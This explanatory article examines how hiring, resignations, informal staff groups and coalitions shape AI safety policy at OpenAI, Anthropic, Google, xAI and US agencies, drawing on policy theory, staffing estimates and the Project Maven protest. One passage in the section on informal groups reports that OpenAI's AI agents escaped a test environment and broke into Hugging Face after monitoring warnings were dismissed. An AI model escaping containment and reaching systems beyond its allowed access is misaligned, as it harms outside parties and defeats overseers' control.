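# How Internal Disputes and Staff Turnover Shape AI Safety Policy in Companies and Governments

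## How AI safety policy is made and who disputes it

An organisation's AI safety policy is how it deals with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It consists of written safety rules, the staff and computing given to safety work, and individual decisions to train, release, delay or publish. Developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) make much of this policy, and government bodies that test or regulate the models make the rest. People inside both disagree about how much caution AI needs, and policy often changes when people who hold one view join, gain a post, leave or lose their jobs. Turnover, the replacement of an organisation's people for any reason, is therefore a possible explanation for many policy changes, though rarely the only one, because competition, money, law and new AI capabilities also affect these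 decisions.

OpenAI offers an example of each component. Its written rules include the Preparedness Framework, updated in 2025. This is a frontier safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI put staff time and computing into Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments from 2019 for measuring how well a learning program avoids hazards. In 2025 it decided to publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for Operator, an AI agent that works in a web browser. Each component can change without the others. For example, a company can reassign the people who apply its rules without changing the rules themselves, and an outsider who reads only the rules will not see the change.

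### Who decides, and who else has influence

Only a few people have formal authority to decide AI safety policy. At an AI developer, the board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, though he returned within days. The chief executive decides on major releases and allocates staff and computing power among teams. Some developers also have a safety committee that reviews a model's risks, and its influence depends on whether it can stop a release or only advise against one. The head of safety runs the testing teams and usually recommends rather than decides.

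In government, a minister or president sets the direction and normally has a say in who leads the agency. The agency head chooses the agency's priorities. Career staff, who stay when governments change, design the tests and draft the advice. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and has this kind of hierarchy above its technical staff.

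Staff without authority can still affect decisions, mostly through what they know. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) documents this in British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Treasury officials controlled both the advice that reached the finance minister and the forecasts behind it, so ministers could push policy somewhat in one direction but lacked the expertise to take control of it from their officials. In 1971 the Bank of England proposed a new system of monetary control, and the Treasury, unable to examine it fully, gave it a cursory review and passed it on to the government. The people who test an AI model are in a comparable position. They choose which tests to run and how to word ambiguous results, and a chief executive facing a launch date may have no other source of information.

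People who lack the right to decide can still use information and other resources. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) lists information with formal legal authority, public opinion, money, skilful leadership and supporters whom a group can mobilise. Such supporters include employees who sign a letter together or could leave together.

### The main positions

People who prioritize catastrophic risk believe advanced AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control. Because nobody could reverse such an outcome, they argue that developers should wait to train or release a more powerful model until they have good evidence that doing so is safe.

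People who prioritise present harms point to the damage existing AI systems already do through discrimination, lost work and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many of them distrust the word "safety". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) argues that talk of safety favours technical and compliance staff, and that talk of "alignment" (making a model's behaviour match human intentions) sidelines affected communities and social scientists. The paper also cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI executives who dwelt on catastrophe while deflecting questions about jobs.

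Advocates of fast development and wide release argue that if AI will speed up medicine and economic growth, delaying it also harms people, even though nobody can identify them. They add that engineers find most faults once a system is in use, and that wide access keeps a small group of companies from controlling the technology.

People who put national security first worry most that a rival state will take the lead in AI. They want the government to help domestic developers stay ahead, protect models from theft, and test whether models could be used in weapons or cyberattacks. They can therefore side with advocates of caution on testing and with advocates of fast development on speed.

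### The words OpenAI uses in public

Wilfley and her colleagues tried to measure which of these concerns a leading developer voices in public. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 publications mentioning ethics that OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They sorted related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and tallied each concept by year. In a second analysis, they converted frequent phrases of two or three words into numerical representations of their meaning, used a clustering program to group similar phrases, and labelled the groups by hand. Finally, they read the texts containing "ethics" or its variants to see how the word was used.

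The yearly counts for the website articles include these:

| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer in 2024, and the word was part of his former job title at Uber. The word was more common in academic publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the researchers screened. In 2017, "policy" was mostly a technical term for the rule a trained program uses to pick its next action, but by 2023 it mostly referred to governance, in phrases such as "usage policy".

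Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and they call this ethics-washing, the use of moral language for reputation rather than as a constraint. Their counts of words on OpenAI's website are better evidence that safety dominates than that ethics was lost. The word "ethics" was absent until 2019 and reached its highest count in 2024, so OpenAI seems never to have adopted it, rather than to have dropped it. The counts are also not adjusted for how much text the company published each year, so part of the rise in "safety" and "risk" may simply reflect more text. The ratio of "safety" to "ethics" within a year avoids that problem, and it rose from about 60 to 1 in 2019 to 98 to 1 in 2024.

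Word counts also cannot show who chose the words. The big jump in the counts came in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, when a US Senate subcommittee was also holding hearings on AI. The new vocabulary could have come from new staff, lawyers answering legislators, or a sales team answering customers.

### How members and coalitions change policy

The standard terms for what a discontented member can do come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in *Exit, Voice, and the State* distinguishes voice, which is complaining while remaining a member in the hope of improving matters, from exit, which is leaving. Voice gives more information about what is wrong. In an example from Lowenstein (2025), a diner who says that the hamburger is overcooked identifies the fault, whereas one who stops coming may have had any number of reasons. *Models of Man and Models of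 Policy* draws the same contrast for organisations generally and adds that loyalty affects which course people take. Lowenstein also notes that people can leave after speaking up but can no longer speak from inside once they have left. A safety researcher who resigns may make a strong impression once, but will be absent from the next internal argument.

Hirschman's scheme is about individuals, whereas Hall's distinguishes three orders of policy change. First-order change alters the settings of a policy's instruments, second-order change replaces the instruments but keeps the goals, and third-order change also reorders the goals. In state support for the elderly, for example, the goal is to relieve their money problems, the instrument may be a pension, and its setting is the amount paid. At an AI developer, lowering the test score at which a model counts as dangerous would be first-order change.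 Moving the tests from in-house staff to outside auditors would be second-order. Changing whether speed of release ranks above preventing catastrophe would be third-order.

Hall found that different people drove the different orders of change. Civil servants and central bankers initiated the changes of settings and instruments he studied, largely because they were dissatisfied with how earlier policy had worked. Politicians and journalists drove the change of goals, in which British governments stopped managing the economy chiefly to limit unemployment and turned to monetarism, which puts control of inflation and the money supply first. Most government economists were about as attached to the old doctrine in 1979 as in 1970. If AI organisations behave similarly, turnover among ordinary staff will show up mainly in settings and instruments, and a change of goals will need new people in the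 posts with authority. That assumption is quite uncertain, because Hall studied one field in one country and himself warned that no single case could settle the matter.

Paul Sabatier, another political scientist, studied policy through groups he called advocacy coalitions. Weible and Nohrstedt define an advocacy coalition as a set of people who share core beliefs about a policy and coordinate their behaviour to a nontrivial degree. Members may be officials, company staff, researchers or journalists. Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007) sort beliefs into three levels in *Theories of the Policy Process*. Deep beliefs about human nature and the role of government hardly change after childhood. Core beliefs about a policy field, such as whose welfare matters most in it, are also very hard to change. Secondary beliefs about particular rules or budgets change more easily, so opponents can sometimes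 agree on them. Around Lake Tahoe, people who wanted to build and people who wanted to preserve the land could both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion was severe. The disputes over AI seem to be about core beliefs, so opponents may agree on a testing rule without changing those beliefs.

Sabatier's best-known prediction is that the core of a programme will not change significantly while the coalition that created it stays in power, unless a higher authority imposes the change. B. T. Heinmiller refines this in *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023), arguing that change depends on whether the defenders of existing policy control a veto player, someone whose agreement the change requires. If so, one resignation from a committee that can block a release might matter more than twenty from a research team.

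Coalition theorists now recognise four routes to major policy change: events outside the policy field, events inside it, learning, and negotiated agreement. None is sufficient, since somebody has to exploit the opening. Personnel changes can play a part in more than one of these routes. Sabatier counts a change of governing coalition among the outside events, and Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier (1993) listed turnover of individuals among the processes of learning. By that definition, an organisation can "learn" a new view of risk without any of its members changing their mind.

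The theory fits AI imperfectly. Sabatier built it for periods of a decade or more and for mature fields with long-established specialists and agencies, whereas OpenAI was founded only in 2015. Allegiances in such a young field may shift faster than he would expect. The evidence for the theory also has a weakness. Nohrstedt and Weible observe that most studies of policy change in this tradition describe a single case and confirm one of the four routes. Someone who looks for turnover in one case at a time will probably find it too.

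### When turnover counts as a cause

The order of events, the mechanism, and the strength of rival causes help show whether turnover changed a policy or merely happened around the same time. Hall's account of Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979 and made monetarism government policy, illustrates each of these three tests.

For staff turnover to explain a policy change, the people must change before the policy is decided, which can be months before it is announced. Staff often leave because they have already lost the argument, in which case the policy explains the departures. Britain's move toward monetarism began around 1976, when the Labour government before Thatcher's experimented with targets for the money supply. Thatcher's arrival can therefore explain the sharper break after 1979 but not the first steps.

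A mechanism is a chain of acts that connects the new people to the new policy. Thatcher filled the cabinet's economic committees with monetarists, brought in an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser, and promoted civil servants who were sympathetic or pliable. By 1982 the working routines of the Treasury and the Bank of England had changed. But between 1981 and 1985 officials persuaded ministers to give up strict monetary targets as unworkable. For an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would be a memo, a vote, a reassigned budget or a named person who overruled another. If all we know is that a new policy followed a new appointment, the case meets the first test but doesn't show a mechanism.

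The policy might have changed even without Thatcher. Britain in the 1970s had rising inflation, failed forecasts and financial markets that reacted badly to the old approach, all of which are strong alternative explanations. Hall compares her with Edward Heath, an earlier Conservative prime minister elected on similar promises. Both faced recession and heavy pressure to stimulate the economy, but only Heath reversed course, so economic pressure alone cannot explain the difference. However, Thatcher also had a worked-out doctrine and could learn from Heath's failure, so the comparison does not separate her influence from that of her ideas.

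The closest comparison for an AI company that lost senior staff is another developer that kept its own while facing the same competitors, laws and technical advances. If both companies changed their policies in the same way at the same time, turnover at the first probably made little difference. But there are only a few such developers, and they watch one another closely, so one company's policy change can create competitive pressure on another to change its own.

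## How hiring and departures change the balance of views

In a 1987 article, *The People Make the Place*, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the best-known account of how turnover changes an organisation. He argued that an organisation's character comes from its people, and that the way they join and leave makes them more alike over time.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

The process begins with attraction, in which people apply to organisations where they expect to fit in. News about an AI developer can affect who applies to it. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had misled the board about the company's safety standards. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in Fortune that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers.

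The organisation then chooses among its applicants, and interviewers tend to favour candidates who share their goals and values. A team under pressure to release a product may see a candidate with many worries about it as a poor fit, even if nobody has told the team to screen for opinions.

Attrition comes next, as staff who turn out not to fit resign or lose their jobs. Those who remain resemble one another more than the original recruits did. They then interview the next applicants and shape the organisation's reputation, which restarts the cycle. Schneider thought founders had an especially lasting influence because they choose the first staff. AURA Lab, a university research site, uses the model to explain why workplaces feel distinctive and perpetuate themselves.

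Evidence for the attraction step is mixed. In the experiment in *Do People Make the Place?*, each participant chose between job offers from two organisations. Of the psychological needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organisation and those who chose the other, which supports Schneider weakly. However, beliefs about whether a technology could kill millions of people may influence a choice of employer more than a general need for achievement does.

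An organisation can also grow more uniform without turnover, if its members adjust their opinions to match their colleagues'. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024) in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* that the majority's opinion and people's incentives determine which views seem reasonable at an AI company, so it is unsurprising when staff conclude that their own company should win the race. A survey showing that staff had become less worried about risk would not reveal whether the worried people had left or changed their minds.

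### Dilution and selective attrition compared

Departures attract more attention than hiring, but in a fast-growing company hiring can matter more. Suppose a developer has 100 staff, of whom 30 put safety first. During a year 20% of those 30 leave, and so do 10% of the other 70. The company loses 6 safety-first staff and 7 others, and keeps 24 and 63. It also hires 100 people, 10 of whom put safety first. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to separate the effects:

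| Case | Safety-first staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Selective attrition and hiring | 34 | 187 | 18% |
| Equal 10% departures and the same hiring | 37 | 190 | 19% |
| Selective attrition and no hiring | 24 | 87 | 28% |

Most of the fall in the share of safety-first staff comes from dilution by new hires. If safety-first staff had left at the same rate as everyone else, their share would still have dropped to 19%. Their higher departure rate accounts for between 1 and 2.5 percentage points of the nearly 12-point fall, depending on whether the calculation removes this effect before or after adding the new staff.

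The number of safety-first staff also rose, from 30 to 34. The company could truthfully announce that it employed more of them than ever, even if critics pointed out that their share had fallen by more than a third.

The same calculation works for any organisation. Let *s* be the initial share of safety-first staff, *a* their departure rate and *b* the departure rate of the others. Let *h* be the number of new hires divided by the initial number of staff, and *q* the share of those hires who put safety first. The new share is:

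(*s*(1 − *a*) + *hq*) / (*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*) + *h*)

With rapid growth, *h* is large and *q* mostly determines the result. To keep the share at 30%, the invented company would have needed about 32 safety-first people among its 100 hires instead of 10. With no growth, the gap between *a* and *b* matters more because its effect builds up over time. Five years of the same departure rates without any hiring would lower the share to 19%, about as far as the one year of doubling did. Resignations may therefore threaten a safety team more than recruitment does in a stable agency, while the reverse may be true in a fast-growing company.

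### Departures from OpenAI

In 2020 and 2021 Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which they said would focus more on safety. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column that Mint carried in 2026, reports Amodei's complaint that OpenAI had become too commercial. The blogger Dubach says roughly fourteen researchers followed Amodei. Not all of them were safety specialists, and Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore lost experienced model builders as well as advocates of caution.

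Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees by February 2026. Olson (2026) describes its "mission-obsessed culture" and traces it to founders who thought OpenAI was too relaxed about risks to humanity's survival. Schneider's account predicts this kind of lasting founder influence. But Amodei still runs the company, so the culture may come as much from his authority as from the company's hiring.

Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, gave the most specific figures for a later round of departures. In August 2024 he told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems able to do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained. Those who left included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led a safety team that OpenAI closed after they resigned, and John Schulman, a co-founder.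 Kokotajlo didn't think they had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up".

Losing 14 of 30 people is a 47% loss, far above the 20% in the invented example. If 14 of that company's 30 safety-first staff left, along with 10% of the others, the safety-first share would fall from 30% to 20% with no hiring. Selective attrition on this scale could lower the share as much as dilution does, at least for a year.

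The figure may be unreliable because it is an approximate count by one critic who had already left the company. He could not explain every resignation, but he suspected that many of those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, so counting only the people still on the original projects would exaggerate the loss. OpenAI's spokesperson defended its safety record and its scientific approach to risk but did not give an alternative figure. Without a departure rate for the rest of OpenAI's staff over the same months, nobody can say how selective the departures were.

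The people arriving also mattered. In the same period, OpenAI hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to lead strategic initiatives. It also appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Counts of departures often omit such arrivals. Lempel compiled an informal list of safety-relevant people who had left OpenAI since Anthropic's founding, and warned readers that he had not recorded new hires in the same way. A list like this can't show whether a group shrank, because new members may have replaced those who left.

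Staff have continued to move from OpenAI to Anthropic. Leike and Schulman both moved in 2024, though Schulman stayed only about six months. In July 2026, as OpenAI prepared to go public, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a top safety and policy executive would leave that month and that several former staff had already moved to Anthropic. Departures can also be involuntary. In October 2026, Zvi reported in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in the same week that another employee resigned in protest.

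### Estimates of safety staff in 2026

The developers do not publish how many people work on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give figures to a Mint columnist, who then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and found 373 people who worked on safety across the four companies, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees.

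Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including people who make models follow human values, people who keep systems secure, and people who try to prevent chatbots from worsening users' mental health. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and some participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for finding faults. These choices could make the total too high. But the search would miss anyone without an informative public profile, and many researchers at AI companies have the generic title "member of technical staff".

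OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said it spreads safety work across its main teams, so the estimate of 119 for its staff left out many people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. That objection is reasonable but hard to check, because outsiders would need to know how much time those teams spend on safety work and whether they set it aside when a release is due.

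Anthropic's 119 safety staff would be about 6% of Olson's rough total of 2,000 employees. The other three companies would together have about 254 safety staff among some 9,000 people, or just under 3%. That difference would fit Schneider's account, since Anthropic was founded on a promise of safety and should attract people who care about it. But the two totals come from different sources, and a company that advertises its safety work may simply have more employees who mention safety on LinkedIn.

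Comparing Glass.ai's figures with Kokotajlo's 16 doesn't show that safety staffing has recovered. He counted people working on the dangers of future systems, whereas Glass.ai included people who deal with today's products. Estimating the trend would require counts from at least two years that use the same definition, and measuring retention would require following named people from one year to the next. Narrower estimates, which count the researchers behind a company's published safety work, miss people who work on safety part of the time.

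OpenAI's growth makes the lack of a trend more serious. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on a small news site, relayed a plan to nearly double the company's staff to 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI does so, its safety staff will also have to nearly double to remain the same share of the company. OpenAI told Mint's columnist that its safety teams were large and growing, which could be true even if their share of staff fell.

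Counts of safety staff leave out people on other teams who prioritize safety. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google in 2026 because he thought AI was advancing too fast. He worked on chips to make AI faster and cheaper. His departure changed the balance of views at Google DeepMind but would not change its number of safety staff.

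### Evidence from the US civil service

Governments keep much better personnel records than AI developers publish, and elections regularly give officials new leaders with different aims. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) uses records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. The study excludes political appointees, and its data omit the Department of Defense and people in sensitive roles.

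In their model, an official's decision to leave depends on influence as well as disagreement. An official's satisfaction rises with pay and benefits, and falls with the square of the distance between the agency's policy and the one the official wants. Suppose the official wants *x*, the president wants *p*, and the official's influence is *α*, between 0 and 1. The agency's policy is then *αx* + (1 − *α*)*p*, and the official's dissatisfaction with it is proportional to (1 − *α*)²(*x* − *p*)². An official whose influence falls from one half to zero becomes four times as dissatisfied with policy, even though neither side has changed its position. Officials who still have some influence have a reason to stay, because they would lose it by leaving. Kokotajlo's complaint that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" fits this model well.

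To test how disagreement with the president affects departures, Bolton and colleagues used experts' ratings of agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. They called an agency mismatched if it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democrat. They then estimated each employee's chance of leaving in a given year, allowing for age, education, length of service, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

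Senior career executives, the permanent officials just below the political appointees, were the most responsive. About 7.7% of them left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a new president's first year, a difference of about 110 departures from a corps of 7,000. Working in a mismatched agency raised the departure rate by half a percentage point on average, and by 1.7 points in a president's third year. The effect then faded and reversed in some later years, possibly because those who disagreed most had already left.

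These effects add up over several years. The model predicted that 19.75% of senior executives would leave over three years if the president did not change and their agency was a high priority for the president and not mismatched. A new president, a mismatch and low priority together raised the prediction to 25.85%, a relative increase of 30.9%. Politics had little effect on departures below the senior executives. Mid-level managers were slightly less likely than usual to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because departures above them created chances of promotion.

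Since the ratings describe whole agencies, this study cannot show which people left a mismatched agency. To study individuals, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, linked federal personnel records for 1997–2019 to voter registrations. They matched almost two million people, about two-thirds of their sample, and used party affiliation to measure ideology.

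About 80% of political appointees were Democrats under Clinton and Obama, compared with about 30% under Bush and Trump. The share of Democrats among career staff hardly changed. Hiring into the senior career ranks tilted slightly toward the president's party, with new senior executives 5.7% more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president and 10.1% more likely to be Republicans under a Republican one. Appointees may have favored candidates from their own party, or people with good offers elsewhere may have avoided working for a president they disliked.

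Most officials who disagree with the government therefore stay, and Spenkuch and colleagues measured how this affects their work, using about 1.08 million contracts handled by some 15,000 procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government. They compared each officer with the same officer under a president of the other party, so differences in ability between officers could not explain the result. When the officer and president belonged to different parties, cost overruns were higher by about 1% of the contract's initial value, a relative increase of about 6% given the average overrun of 18.6%. The effect was largely confined to contracts of $25,000 or more, where an officer's effort probably matters more.

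Workload, type of contract and career prospects did not explain the difference. The researchers interpret the overruns as an effect of morale. In a separate survey, federal employees reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission when their own party held the White House. If the same holds at AI developers, safety staff who stay after losing an argument may test models less thoroughly, and counting resignations would miss that part of the harm.

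Neither study suggests that disagreement normally drives out half of a group within months. If safety-first staff in the invented company left at 9.7% a year and the others at 8%, the safety-first share would fall only from 30% to 29.6% after a year without hiring. But federal employees have strong job protection and long careers to lose, while a well-known AI researcher can often find similar work at a competitor. The civil service figures are therefore probably too low for AI developers but closer for AI agencies staffed by career officials.

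### Whether departures weaken safety overall

A departure that weakens one developer's safety work may strengthen another's. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry has as many safety researchers as before. The move may improve safety overall if the new employer gives the researcher more computing power or more say over releases. But it may also reduce safety, because losing an advocate of caution probably matters more to an organisation with few of them than gaining one does to an organisation with many. If cautious researchers keep moving to more cautious employers, the least cautious developer could end up with almost nobody to object.

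Founding Anthropic gave cautious researchers somewhere else to work, but it also added another company competing to release powerful models. Anthropic's policies do not always favour strict control. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises the company for circulating a draft federal bill that would have let the government halt a model's training only if it persuaded a court that there was an imminent risk. Each order would have expired after 45 days. Anthropic also loses safety staff. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported in February 2026 that the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team had resigned in the same week as a researcher at OpenAI.

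Wiblin also gives a reason to think that departures, or the fear of them, can improve safety at the company losing staff. He argues that AI companies worry about their staff deciding that they work for "the bad guys", since this would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. This pressure should be strongest when those people have other offers and are hard to replace.

Many departures have little to do with safety. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by February 2026, six of the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left, five of them within a year. Kyle Kosic had gone to OpenAI, Igor Babuschkin had started a venture capital firm, and Greg Yang had left because of his health. The reasons for the other exits were unclear. These departures came amid reports of tension over the pace of product development, and xAI had just merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

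xAI lost half of its founders, about the same proportion as in the losses Kokotajlo reported at OpenAI, though over a longer period. A high departure rate alone is therefore poor evidence of a dispute over safety. But a departure can affect safety whatever its motive. Jimmy Ba, one of the founders who left xAI that February, had led its research and safety efforts. He thanked Musk and promised to remain a friend of the team, but xAI still had to find someone else to do that work.

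## Informal groups and their outside contacts

An informal group forms when people who trust one another and agree on a plan act together on AI safety policy without a formal mandate. Its members may work for several employers, including competitors. A small group of this kind can influence policy more than a larger number of people who object separately. Counting the staff who hold a view does not measure how well they work together.

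### How informal groups form

Members often know one another before any dispute begins. Training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers to AI safety with mentors from developers and nonprofits, and many newcomers later work at one or the other. Personal ties and funding can also overlap. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

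The political scientist Hugh Heclo described groups like this in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978). He challenged the idea that an agency, a congressional committee and an industry lobby usually settled US policy among themselves. He saw looser networks of officials, academics, consultants and campaigners who knew a subject well. People constantly joined and left these issue networks, often disagreed, and gained influence from a reputation for expertise. Heclo worried that such specialists would become remote from the public.

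Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) describes a more united group, the epistemic community. Its members are recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Haas argued that leaders turn to these experts when they face a technical problem they don't understand. Members of the advocacy coalitions described earlier also share beliefs but need no special expertise.

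Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues apply Haas's term to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that the field's online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions spread a common set of moral convictions and claims about AI, and that members carry these into companies, universities and policy organisations.

The term only partly fits AI safety. People in the field disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether a cautious person should work for an AI developer. They also have no agreed way to test predictions about systems that nobody has built. AI safety is probably closer to Heclo's issue network, with smaller groups inside it that agree enough to act together.

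### How informal groups influence policy

A group can pass information to people with authority, or to outsiders who can put pressure on them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failed attempt to warn executives. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a letter from members of Congress that cites the New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

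Drafting a proposal gives a group more control over the result. Busy executives who would not have written a proposal themselves may accept or amend one they are given, and the group decides which options it includes.

Members can also help allies get positions of authority. In an earlier study of pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments supported stronger controls where ecologists and marine scientists had gained positions in the administration. Members of an AI safety group could likewise recommend a colleague to run a testing team, and similar networks supply candidates for AI posts in the White House.

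Finally, a group can threaten collective action. A company can easily absorb one resignation, but hundreds at once could stop it from working, which is why the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 had such force. The threat gives employees' objections some of the power of resignations before anyone has left, but only if management believes the signatories would follow through.

### Google and Project Maven

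In 2018, Google staff acted collectively against the company's contract for Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense had started the year before to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Google supplied software that helped identify objects in the images. It described the use as non-offensive because people would review what the software flagged. Many employees learned of the work only in early 2018, when colleagues began discussing it internally and Gizmodo reported it.

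Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed the letter when the New York Times published it in April, and the total later reached about 4,000, or nearly 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 staff. About a dozen employees resigned.

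On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The campaign won less than it asked for, because Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it and said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

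The evidence that staff caused this change is strong. Their protest came first, and Gizmodo reported that Greene told employees the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google also had a financial reason to continue, since the work could grow to $250 million a year, according to leaked internal emails. The campaign did not stop Maven itself, which continued with other contractors.

Several organisers soon left. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who had helped lead staff activism, resigned in early 2019. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the opposition to Maven, left that July after saying Google had retaliated against her. In November 2019 Google fired four activists, some of whom had protested against its work for US border agencies. Google accused them of repeatedly violating its data security policies, while they said it was punishing them for organising.

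Google meanwhile rebuilt its military business. In 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Google dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

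Google has since moved further into military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it put Google's Gemini model on a new AI platform for its personnel. In April 2026 several hundred employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. The Information reported within days that Google had signed a classified agreement anyway.

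### Why Google dropped its weapons pledge

The pledge survived for more than five years after Whittaker left, and no public memo or testimony shows executives deciding that they could abandon it because the organisers had gone. The loss of organisers remains a possible explanation, since they left before the pledge was dropped.

Turnover at the top explains little either, because the people with formal authority over the pledge mostly stayed and changed their position. Greene left in 2019, and her successor, Thomas Kurian, pursued government customers more actively, which could explain the growth in contracts. But Pichai was chief executive both when Google made the pledge and when it dropped it. When Google bought Hassabis's company in 2014, he reportedly secured a promise that the military would not use DeepMind's technology, but in 2025 he defended the new principles.

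Military demand and competition fit the timing of Google's change better. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies, and Anthropic announced a partnership to supply its models to them. These companies had different staff and histories of protest, yet all moved toward military work within about a year of Google's change, which suggests a common cause.

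Turnover may still have made it easier for Google to drop the pledge. Its parent company had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, so even if nobody had left since the Maven letter, more than half of them would have arrived after it. The dismissals of 2019 and 2024 also showed remaining staff that they could be fired for protesting. Competition probably explains why Google wanted to drop the pledge, but fear of dismissal and the shrinking share of staff who had been there for the Maven letter help explain why so few people opposed it.

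Customer demand only partly determines a company's policy. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's founders still ran the company and had personally adopted those limits, which suggests that committed leaders can resist a powerful customer, at least for a time.

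### "Pacing the Frontier"

The Maven letter put pressure on one employer, while the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was aimed at the US government. Staff from several leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. They wanted the government to slow the development of the most advanced AI, through an international effort, so that safety research could catch up. The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

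Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8–10% of staff at the leading developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 staff. If her guess is right, the share of staff who signed the letter was about twice the share of Google staff who signed the Maven letter.

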